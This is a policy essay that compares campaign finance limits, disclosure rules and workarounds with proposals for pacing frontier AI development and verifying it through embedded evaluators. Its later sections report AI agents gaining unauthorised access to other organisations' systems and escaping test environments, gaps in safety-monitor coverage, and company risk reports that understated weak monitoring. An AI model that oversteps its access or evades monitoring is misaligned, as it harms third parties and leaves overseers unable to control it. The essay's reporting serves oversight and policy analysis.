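New York City rewards candidates much better for accepting a limit. In 2025 a candidate for mayor who joined its programme could spend up to $7.9 million in the primary and the same again in the general election. The city added eight dollars to each dollar of a resident's first $250. A candidate with enough small donors could receive up to $7.05 million in public money per election, or 89 percent of the spending limit, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board's *2025 Citywide Elections*.

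Zohran Mamdani raised just under $4 million from donors, received $12.8 million from the city and won. The city paid candidates a total of about $83 million in the 2025 elections, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board (2025).

The programme reduces R with a trigger provision, a rule that relaxes a limit or pays extra money when a rival spends more than a set amount. If a candidate outside the programme raises or spends more than half the limit, the limit for participants rises by 50 percent. If that candidate passes three times the limit, participants no longer have a limit. The city does not pay participants extra, and the Supreme Court ruled against such payments in 2011.

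Only candidates can set off the trigger, but independent groups spent a record $83 million in 2025, about as much as the city paid out. The NYC Campaign Finance Board (2026) found that 84 percent of the spending in support of candidates backed ones who lost. Publicly funded candidates can evidently win despite heavy outside spending. But the figure is weak evidence that such spending has little effect, because one expensive race for mayor could account for much of it.

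Mamdani plans to leave the programme for his 2029 re-election campaign, Donaldson and McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani raises $304,000 in first reelection filing*. Common Cause New York's *Common Cause NY Calls on Mamdani to Reconsider Foregoing Matching Funds* (2026) refers to reports that he wants private money to gain national influence. The calculation that led Obama to opt out may also apply here. The match helps a newcomer with few donors, but a famous mayor can raise far more without it.

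New York State's programme was open to candidates for governor for the first time in 2026, and it paid each no more than $3.5 million for the general election. The Republican challenger, Bruce Blakeman, took the full amount. *Kathy Hochul outspent Bruce Blakeman by $15M in governor's race, records show* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul declined to take part, spent $45 million and won by 20 points. The maximum payment was less than 8 percent of what she spent. The programme rewards small donations rather than restraint, since it does not require participants to limit their spending, and Blakeman spent more than $30 million.

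When candidates for governor refused Connecticut's public campaign money, the state responded by offering more. Both nominees had turned the money down in two elections in a row and largely paid for their own campaigns. The general-election grant was then $7.7 million, News From The States reported. After the state legislature changed the programme, a nominee in 2026 could expect at least $15.4 million, according to Only In Bridgeport's *Republican Erin Stewart Qualifies Early For Governor Public Campaign Financing*. The legislature also added a payment before the party conventions, and Erin Stewart and Ryan Fazio, both candidates for governor, each received $806,875 early in the year.

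Josh Elliott, who challenged Governor Ned Lamont in the Democratic primary, received $3.75 million. News From The States linked Lamont's spending to Elliott's larger resources. This fits the contest model, in which a stronger challenger gives the favourite a reason to spend more. A grant that brings a weaker candidate into the race can raise total spending even if that candidate obeys a limit.

In Maine, the use of public campaign funding depends on the office. Candidates for the legislature received $3.6 million in 2018 and $4.5 million in 2024, though participation fell slightly at the end of that period, according to *Fiscal Status Report* (Wayne, 2026). Candidates for governor must collect 3,200 donations of $5 to qualify. James Libby, a Republican state senator, failed to qualify in 2026 and left the race, the radio station 98.9 WCLZ reported.

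### What AI companies have been offered

No government is known to have paid a frontier developer to train more slowly, though governments have offered or proposed rewards for other kinds of good behaviour.

The closest example is the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that signed it could expect less paperwork and more legal certainty under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks, but the code doesn't limit how fast they build new models, so signing was a much smaller sacrifice than a slowdown would be.

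Protection from lawsuits is another possible reward. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives companies a defence against claims under that law if they follow a federal framework for managing AI risks. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal bill the same year that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published certain information about their models. Neither measure makes protection conditional on restraint in training.

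Government contracts seem the closest equivalent to a campaign grant, but they are small compared with the companies' other funding. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 raised about 400 times that amount. A contract could still attract a company because of the influence it brings, but a company would be unlikely to delay its next model for the money.

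Computing power and faster approval would be worth more to the companies. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres to companies that met conditions, including security standards. But both rewards would speed up the development that a limit is meant to slow. A developer that waited 90 days and then received enough chips to train its next model three months sooner would have lost no time overall. A government could restrict the chips to safety research or serving customers, but it would also have to monitor the company's own chips, since the company could move that work to the new chips and use its own for training.

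### How long a reward would last

The presidential grant remained attractive for eight elections. A reward for AI companies would probably stop being attractive much sooner, because the gain from refusing it is growing faster. Suppose a reward starts out worth k times what a company would gain by refusing it. If that gain grows by a factor of g each year and the reward by a factor of h, the company will accept for ln k ÷ ln(g/h) years. The table is based on the assumption that the reward grows by 4 percent a year, roughly as the presidential grant did.

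| Yearly growth in the gain from refusing | Reward starts at twice the gain | Reward starts at ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.8 years | 16 years |
| Doubles | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |
| Triples | 8 months | 2.2 years |

Connecticut could double its grant after two failed elections and attract candidates again. But if an AI company's gain from refusing a limit doubles each year, doubling the reward keeps the company in the agreement for only about one more year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, which suggests the lower rows are more realistic, although revenue is only a rough guide to the gain from racing.

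A reward would stay effective longer if its value rose with the prize. The value of protection from lawsuits might, because a company with more users and more capable models has more to lose in court. But this protection would also weaken one of the company's reasons to be careful, and people harmed by its models would have less chance of compensation.

A government can also reduce the reward it must pay for restraint by changing when the limit takes effect. In Tullock's $20 million contest, each candidate's expected gain is $5 million without a limit and $9 million if both accept a limit of $1 million. But if one has already accepted, the other can expect to gain about $12.1 million by declining, so the reward for accepting would have to exceed $3 million. If the limit binds neither candidate until both accept, a candidate who declines can expect to gain only $5 million, so both accept without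 any reward.

The presidential system paid each nominee who accepted its spending limit, regardless of what the other did, so Obama could decline while McCain remained bound by the limit. An AI deal that took effect only once all the leading developers had joined would remove that advantage and could cost the government far less. This is an inference from a model with equal rivals. Any one developer could block the deal, and a company with a large lead might do so because it could lose more from the limit than it saved from the truce. Rivals abroad would also have to join, or companies at home would still fear losing to them.

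Even a generous offer will work only if companies trust the government to keep providing the benefits. President Trump revoked Biden's order on federal land six months after it was signed, and Congress emptied most of the presidential fund once nominees had stopped using it. A developer that gave up a lead in return for several years of benefits could lose them after an election and have no way to recover the lead. Paying in advance would reduce this risk, but the government would then need a way to take the money back from a company that broke the agreement.

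## Requiring disclosure

Governments that pay for restraint, and rivals who promise it to each other, need to know whether it is happening. Disclosure rules can supply that information, and they are easier to pass than limits. The US Supreme Court upheld most federal reporting rules in the same 1976 case in which it struck down compulsory spending limits. The first AI safety laws in California and New York consist mostly of reporting duties.

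### What a rule asks for

A disclosure rule has to settle who reports, what they report, to whom and how soon. Under US federal law, a super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. It must also report its advertising within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race, and within 24 hours for each $1,000 in the last weeks before the vote. The donors' names come later, in monthly or quarterly reports. The last report before a general election covers money received up to 20 days before the vote, so the public may not learn about later donors until December.

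Disclosure reports can restrain a race if voters punish candidates for what the reports show. They can also help officials check compliance with another rule, such as a spending limit. Competitors can hold back more safely if they can see that the others are doing the same. But the same reports can speed a race up. A campaign manager who reads that the opponent raised $8 million last quarter knows how much to match and can use the figure to alarm donors.

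### Britain before the limits

Britain required disclosure without limiting spending for just over thirty years. From 1854 candidates had to give the details of their expenses to election auditors, but no spending cap applied until 1885. Total reported spending fell from about £1.4 million in the election of 1868 to £1.0 million in 1874, then rose to £1.7 million in 1880, and the cost of that election led Parliament to pass the cap.

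These totals are a rough guide. A reform in 1867 had greatly enlarged the electorate, and the number of contested seats varied. Cagé and Dewitte note that the early returns probably understate what candidates spent, because they left out bribes and the reporting rules were poorly enforced. Until 1868, MPs judged complaints about each other's elections. Judges then took over, so some of the later rise may have come from more honest reporting.

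Publishing candidates' spending also did little to embarrass the biggest spenders. Half of the candidates between 1857 and 1884 reported spending less than €81,316, but one reported €1.6 million (both in 2017 euros).

Many voters profited from the campaigns' generous hiring. Officials had no spending limit to check a campaign's spending return against, and rivals saw each other's figures only after the vote.

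The returns became more useful once there was a spending limit to check them against. An election court could now cancel the result if the winner had hidden spending. At Berwick-upon-Tweed in 1923, the winner lost the seat because his agent had arranged with a local printer to take £100 off the official bill.

### A Finnish law without a penalty

A Finnish law of 2000 required elected candidates to report their campaign costs and larger donors, but it set no penalty for those who didn't. In May 2008 Timo Kalli, who led the Centre Party's group in parliament, said openly that he had ignored the law and pointed out that there was no penalty. Journalists then looked at other politicians' reports and found more gaps, including unreported money from a group of businessmen who had backed many Centre candidates.

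Parliament replaced the law within a year. Under the new act, in force since May 2009, candidates for parliament must name anyone who gives them €1,500 or more, and no donor may give one candidate more than €6,000. The National Audit Office checks the reports and can threaten to fine a candidate who fails to file or correct one.

The old law relied on embarrassment, which stopped working once a senior politician admitted to breaking the law and nothing happened to him. The scandal led to a better law, but it is unclear whether voters punished anyone. The Centre Party lost 16 of its 51 seats in 2011, but a dispute over eurozone bailouts dominated that campaign, and Kalli stayed in parliament until 2019.

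### Hiding behind nonprofits and new companies

American reporting rules carry penalties, and donors who want privacy look for legal ways around them. A common way is to give to a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC complies with the rules by reporting the nonprofit's name. At least $26 million of the money behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs in the 2026 midterms came through a nonprofit that was only weeks old, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

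Donors can also hide their identity by giving through a new company, though using one to give in someone else's name is illegal. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleges that unknown donors put more than $2.5 million into six federal committees through a corporation registered in Delaware in 2023.

Groups can also hide their donors until after an election by timing their spending around filing deadlines. A super PAC called Lead Left spent more than $2 million in the last days before Democratic primaries in three states without disclosing its donors, NOTUS reported. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* acknowledges that this is legal. Media reports suggest that Republican groups may have paid for the campaign to help Democrats they thought they could beat. If so, knowing who the donors were would have been especially useful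 to primary voters.

Groups can also hide whom they pay. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation, and its main donors are on record, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that investigation, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network's Republican arm, American Mission, had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants.

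Both companies registered on the same day and list mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The super PACs reported paying them for everything from advertisements to consulting, which suggests that other firms did the work. Campaign Legal Center thinks those firms may have wanted to avoid being seen with an unpopular client, or with a network that works for both parties.

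The group complained to the FEC in May 2026, when the payments totaled a little over $10 million. By late October they had almost quadrupled. The network says its tactics are legal, and the FEC had too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

### Do donors and voters react?

Critics of disclosure argue that it frightens people out of giving. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer tested this in *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) by following individual donors in state elections between 2000 and 2008, as some states made contributions more visible to the public. On average, fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving as a result, and small donors were no more likely to be deterred than others. The donors with most to hide may have moved to channels the state data did not cover, so the study is better evidence about ordinary donors than about the people behind a new nonprofit.

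Disclosure can even raise donations. For *Partisan Interactions* (2017), Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Guillermo Cruces sent letters to 92,000 people who had given to presidential campaigns in 2012, and varied the information in the letters about how visible their gifts were to neighbours. Greater visibility increased later giving by supporters of the locally dominant party and reduced it among supporters of the other one. This suggests that publicity pushes donors towards whatever the people around them approve of, which may not be restraint.

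Voters react to information about who funds political advertisements if someone shows it to them. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested attack advertisements on people and varied who appeared to have paid for them. Attacks from an unknown group worked better than the same kind of attack from a candidate, but telling people about the group's donors removed that advantage.

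Real campaign advertisements rarely make their funders' interests clear. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One AI-funded advertisement, from Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter who sees the name Think Big on the screen can't tell from it that AI money paid for the advertisement.

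In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC commissioned the poll, so the figure is probably too high, and people often tell pollsters that money would change their vote. But the poll helps explain why a group would choose a bland name that doesn't reveal its AI ties in advertisements.

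The best evidence from actual elections comes from audits, which go further than requiring candidates to file reports. In the 1970s the FEC audited candidates in randomly chosen House districts and published the problems it found in their accounts. Wood and Christian Grose found, in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior* (2022), that the audits hurt incumbents in later elections.

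### What rivals do with the numbers

Evidence on how rivals use each other's reports comes mostly from business. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete firms actually charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), concluded that the figures had helped the firms avoid undercutting each other. Because each firm could quickly see when a rival gave a secret discount, fewer gave them. This was bad for Danish builders, but someone trying to calm a race would want rivals to compete less.

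Publishing chief executives' pay seems to have raised it. American companies had to disclose it after 1934, and Alexandre Mas estimates in *Does Disclosure Affect CEO Pay Setting?* (2016) that average pay then rose by 11 to 20 percent relative to other high incomes. Executives could point to what their peers earned, and no board gained by being the only one to hold pay down.

The concrete firms met the same few rivals month after month and profited from a truce, so they needed a way to detect cheating. The two models of AI races discussed earlier differ in a similar way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice, and teams take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms meet repeatedly, and their truce weakens if either can hide its newest AI model.

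Both results suggest that a disclosure rule for AI should require developers to report their restraint while revealing as little as possible about capability. A developer can more safely keep a new model out of its research for 60 days if it knows a rival has done the same, but it has a reason to hurry if it learns that the rival's model doubles the speed of research. This is an inference from theoretical models and two other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

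### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all make developers of the largest models report on safety. The table gives the main duties as of December 2026. The EU column covers general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Models trained on more than 10²⁵ calculations |
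| Public must see | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
| Officials must see | Serious incidents, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Serious incidents, and technical documents on request |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
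| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Unlike Finland's old law, all of these laws carry penalties, but the American fines are close to no penalty for a large company. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion.

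The laws inform the public and the regulator much better than they inform rivals. None requires a company to publish when it finished training a model, when its researchers began using it, or how much computing power its next training run will take. The EU can ask for the computing power used in training but would not pass the figure to competitors. California's summaries of internal risk come closest to what a limit on AI research would need, but developers normally send them every three months, and only to the state's emergency services office. If a company ignored a 60-day wait, the 60 days could be over before its next summary was due.

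Checking such a wait requires only the dates when the company finished the model and when its researchers first used it. Publishing those dates would tell rivals little about how good the model was. But the company would report them itself, as British candidates reported their own spending in the 1860s, so someone would have to be able to verify them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators access to the company. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed evaluators and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes and attacks this passage. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,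 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some of the information could help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. To check a promise to slow down, a rival would most want those same commercial details. An evaluator could get around this by reading them and publishing only a conclusion.

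In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ in who may cut what from the evaluators' reports.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company may do to their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part (it did neither) |
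| METR's November review of Anthropic | The private risk report and other internal data | Redact anything that is not public, though METR may disclose that it did |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | About what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR now has people at two of the three leading developers. It also ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 that included Google and Meta, according to its *Frontier Risk Report*. An evaluator working inside several rivals could in principle tell each of them whether the others had kept a promise, without revealing anyone's secrets. No such arrangement exists yet, because the companies have not promised each other anything that METR could check.

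### What the public version left out

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a company's published account can leave out. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report, before METR had its wider access.

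Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could not have discovered this.

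A second review, in November, examined how AI affects the speed of research. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, though exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

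The public statement was accurate but revealed little, like a campaign filing that lists a newly formed nonprofit as a donor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A pacing rule tied to a threshold would depend on close calls like this one.

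Companies can also be wrong about themselves. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Having to show the files to METR improved Anthropic's own report before METR had published anything.

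OpenAI had a larger discrepancy. Bot Mutiny notes that the company said in March that its safety monitor did not cover less than 0.1 percent of its coding agents' traffic, while outside testers estimated that about 10 percent of eligible internal traffic went unmonitored between May and July. The periods differ, and the two figures may not count the same traffic, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain by definitions alone.

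SE Gyges argues that METR still can't be a real check, because it has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and it is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, but the ties have not stopped METR from publishing findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Its dependence on Anthropic is more worrying. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires it to admit them, but Anthropic could end METR's access when an unwelcome finding mattered most.

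Another problem, which Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with full access would be giving an opinion about safety. It is much easier to establish whether a company waited 60 days before using a new model, so embedded evaluators could probably verify a limit on pace well before they could certify that a model is safe.

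## Closing the ways around a limit

An evaluator inside a company can confirm that the company kept to a limit, but the company may have moved the restricted work somewhere the limit does not apply. American campaign donors have moved their money in a similar way for fifty years.

### From candidates to super PACs

In 1974 Congress capped what one person could give a federal candidate at $1,000 per election. A few years later the Federal Election Commission let parties use donations not subject to the federal limits, which became known as soft money, for state campaigns and for general work such as registering voters. By the late 1990s the parties were spending soft money on television ads that praised or attacked federal candidates but avoided phrases such as "vote for", which would have brought the ads under the limits.

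The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, often called McCain-Feingold after its sponsors, banned national parties from taking soft money. Some large donors turned to 527 groups, which are named after a section of the tax code and could still accept donations of any size. PBS's *Money and Politics in 2004* described these groups as largely "creatures of McCain-Feingold". The film producer Steven Bing gave them $13.9 million, according to Brookings' *Financing the 2004 Election*.

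When one side uses a gap in a limit, the other has a reason to follow. In March 2004 Democratic 527s ran advertisements that helped blunt $40 million of advertising by George W. Bush. The Bush campaign complained to the FEC. When the FEC took no action, Republicans began forming their own 527s, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *With 527s, New Power Players Take Position*.

The FEC later limited contributions to some 527s, depending on what they told donors the money was for. In *Soft Money in the 2006 Election and the Outlook for 2008*, Weissman and Ryan (2007) report that, as a result, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that the FEC had sued, replaced its 527 with a type of nonprofit that does not have to publish its donors. The limits had moved money to where the public could see less of it.

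The court rulings of 2010 then made super PACs possible. Outside groups paid for about 8 percent of televised campaign ads before the rulings and about 28 percent afterwards, according to Balles (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens United*. People may keep using a newer route for money even after the limit on an older one is lifted. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let parties spend without limit in coordination with their candidates, but Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect super PACs to stay popular because donations to parties are still capped.

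The effect of the 2002 ban seems clear in the FEC's totals for independent spending on presidential races (*2008 Presidential Campaign Financial Activity Summarized*, 2009).

| Election | Independent spending |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $1.4 million |
| 2000 | $14.7 million |
| 2004 | $192.4 million |
| 2008 | $168.8 million |

The ban explains only part of the thirteenfold jump in 2004. The Democratic National Committee spent about $120 million of that year's total, and the Republican National Committee spent $53.5 million of the 2008 total. Both raised the money within the contribution limits. The 2000 election had been extremely close, which gave both sides a reason to spend more, and the internet had made small donations easier to collect. Weissman and Ryan add that Democrats expected public financing's low spending limits to hold back their nominee while Bush raised private money for the primaries.

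The totals also cover only spending that openly called for a candidate's election or defeat, so they exclude most of the soft money advertising of 1996 and 2000 and most 527 advertising in 2004. The 527s raised $424 million for the 2004 elections, more than twice the FEC's figure for independent spending on the presidential race. Some of the apparent rise is therefore money already in politics that moved into a category the FEC counts.

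### Does restricted money always find an outlet?

Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, argued that "political money, like water, has to go somewhere". Donors spend because they care who wins and believe money helps, and a limit doesn't change that. If they can't give more to a candidate, they will give to a party, and if the law limits those gifts too, they will pay for independent campaigns.

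The two law professors worried most that the money would end up with single-issue groups, which don't have to appeal to many voters on many issues as candidates and parties do. A Wisconsin commission they quote described a "two-tiered campaign process" in which the state regulated candidates and parties tightly while interest groups campaigned without accountability. Senator Feingold refused soft money in 1998, but it still helped him indirectly. When he fell in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a media blitz for him.

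Three years before the soft money ban, Issacharoff and Karlan predicted something much like the 527s. But less money moved than their water comparison suggests. A Campaign Finance Institute study, summarised by the Center for Effective Government in *Study Looks at Independent 527s in 2004 Election*, put independent 527s at $254 million, or 43 percent of the $591 million in soft money before the ban. Brookings found that corporations that had been large soft money donors mostly stayed out. One likely reason is that the law also stopped federal politicians from asking for such donations. A company that had given to please a party leader gained little by giving to a group the leader could not raise money for.

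The parties replaced much of the money they lost to the ban with donations inside the limits. Public Citizen calculated that they raised $1.2 billion this way in 2004, compared with $1.0 billion in donations of all kinds in 2002, and gained three million donors. A presidential year always brings in more than a midterm year, so the comparison makes the ban look more successful than it was. Television advertising better fits the theory that money, like water, finds a way around barriers. Roll Call's *BCRA Cuts Into State Committee Coffers* (2005) put advertising by 527 groups at more than $140 million, roughly the amount by which state parties had cut theirs.

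The 2010 rulings allow a better test, because they struck down bans on independent spending by corporations or unions in 23 states and left the law unchanged in the others. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines 2021) found that independent spending rose by 127 percent where a ban fell and by 48 percent elsewhere. Since the rise elsewhere must have had other causes, the difference implies that ending a ban raised this spending by about half. That increase alone could still fit the water theory, because the money might have come back from other channels. But the states that lost their bans then cut their top corporate tax rates by about 4 percent relative to similar states, and made it harder to win lawsuits against companies. If corporations had already found equally good ways around the bans, lifting them should have had little effect on policy.

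Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, report much stronger displacement. Companies whose PACs reached the $10,000 limit for a candidate spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle. To isolate the effect of the limit, they compared companies just below it with companies at it. But being unable to give a candidate another few thousand dollars doesn't free up half a million for lobbying, so the companies that reach the limit probably care more about politics to begin with.

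Donors who get around a limit can also get less for their money. Dozens of Democrats in 2026 promised to refuse corporate PAC money but accepted donations from leadership PACs, which members of Congress run and corporate PACs help to fund. In *How corporate PAC money gets to Democrats who swore it off* (Kalra, 2026), the campaign finance expert Michael Beckel points out that companies giving this way lose their direct connection to the candidate.

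But displaced money can do more harm per dollar. Balles found that 73.9 percent of outside groups' advertisements were purely attacks, compared with 30.1 percent of those from candidates and parties. In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization*, La Raja and Schaffner (2015) compared the 20 states with the most professional legislatures. The ideological gap between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican was 1.56 on their scale in states that limited party money and 1.15 in states that did not. They argue that such limits shift power from party officials, who mainly want to win, to ideological donors. States that limit parties may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the 2010 change.

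A limit reduces total harm if d × h is less than 1, where d is the share of the restricted activity that reappears elsewhere and h is how harmful each displaced unit is compared with the original. The Campaign Finance Institute's figures suggest that d was 0.43 for the soft money ban, so the ban backfired only if a dollar given to a 527 group did more than 2.3 times the harm of a dollar given to a party. This test is an inference from these cases, and it can also be applied to AI.

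### South Thanet, 2015

In the last weeks of the 2015 general election campaign, the Conservative candidate in South Thanet, Craig Mackinlay, could spend up to £15,016.38. His party, which had a separate and much higher limit, spent £15.5 million on the national campaign, about a thousand times as much, according to Channel 4's *Tory election expenses defence doesn't stand up*. The Conservatives badly wanted to beat Mackinlay's best-known opponent, Nigel Farage of the UK Independence Party.

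On 23 March party headquarters sent a team to South Thanet under Marion Little, a senior official who in effect ran the campaign. Headquarters paid the team's salaries and hotel bills. None of these costs appeared in Mackinlay's return, which put his spending £178.23 below the limit. The judge, Edis (2019), explained in *R v Mackinlay, Gray and Little* that Little's own costs alone would have exceeded the limit. She also left out two invoices for a leaflet, totalling £238, and that omission alone was enough to make the return false.

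On 26 April a "battle bus" brought in volunteers, and the party treated their travel and accommodation as national spending. The volunteers delivered nearly 7,000 leaflets with Mackinlay's photograph on them, so Edis considered the cost local. In another constituency the volunteers had only carried out a survey for the national party's direct mail, and he accepted that cost as national. The cost of a battle bus could therefore fall under either limit, depending on what the volunteers did.

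Before the trial, the defence argued that free help counts towards a candidate's limit only if the candidate or the agent authorised it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2018). It held that help counts if the candidate uses it or if someone else uses it on the candidate's behalf. The Court did not apply its conclusions to the facts of the case (Eisler, *Formalism and Realism in Campaign Finance Law*).

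In January 2019 the jury cleared Mackinlay, who had signed the return in good faith, and convicted Little of two offences. Edis gave her a nine-month suspended prison sentence. He also blamed a "culture of convenient self-deception" at headquarters, where staff seem to have believed that anything headquarters paid for was national spending.

Parliament narrowed the rule again in the *Elections Act 2022*. Free help now counts only if the candidate or agent directed, authorised or encouraged its use. This protects candidates from liability for help they knew nothing about, but it also gives a party a reason to help without asking. Mackinlay would almost certainly have noticed a team from headquarters, so the change might not have altered his case.

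### Limiting an actor, an activity or an outcome

Britain limits an activity, campaigning on a candidate's behalf, so the limit can apply whoever pays. If it covered only what candidates pay for themselves, party headquarters could have paid for the whole campaign in South Thanet. A rule can also limit an outcome, such as the total promotion that voters see. The pact between Weld and Kerry came close to this, because it could lower a candidate's limit when an outside group spent on the race.

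The AI examples in the table are extensions of the campaign cases, and nobody has tested them.

| What the rule limits | Campaign example | AI example | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor | National parties may not take soft money | Listed companies may not train models above a set size | Someone else does it |
| An activity | Campaigning for a candidate counts, whoever pays | No company may release a new model until 90 days after training | A different activity with the same effect |
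| An outcome | Outside spending changes the candidates' limits | No model above a set level of ability may be in use | Hiding or disputing the measurement |

Limits on actors are the easiest to check, because a regulator has only a short list to watch. Limits on activities cover more, but someone has to decide what each leaflet or experiment was for, and in South Thanet that took nearly four years. Limits on outcomes leave the fewest gaps, but they may punish one competitor for what another does, and for AI they depend on tests that a model or its developer may be able to fool. A workable AI rule would probably limit an activity, apply only to developers above a certain size, and use tests of ability to check whether work has moved outside the limit.

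### Models that never go on sale

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A limit on releases would not slow a company that kept its models internal. Outsiders would also know less about those models, much as the public learned less about donors once the Club for Growth gave up its 527 organization. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

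Lawmakers could cover internal use by starting the limit when training ends, as Amodei's proposed wait does. The main drawback is that researchers need to use the model to test whether it is dangerous. If the law exempts safety testing, companies can use the exemption to develop better models, because finding a model's weaknesses is also a step towards improving it. A regulator would need people inside the company to distinguish safety testing from development. Those people could allow staff to test the new model but not to use it to write training code or design experiments for its successor.

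The European Union's AI Act has a broader exemption, which covers models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as one.

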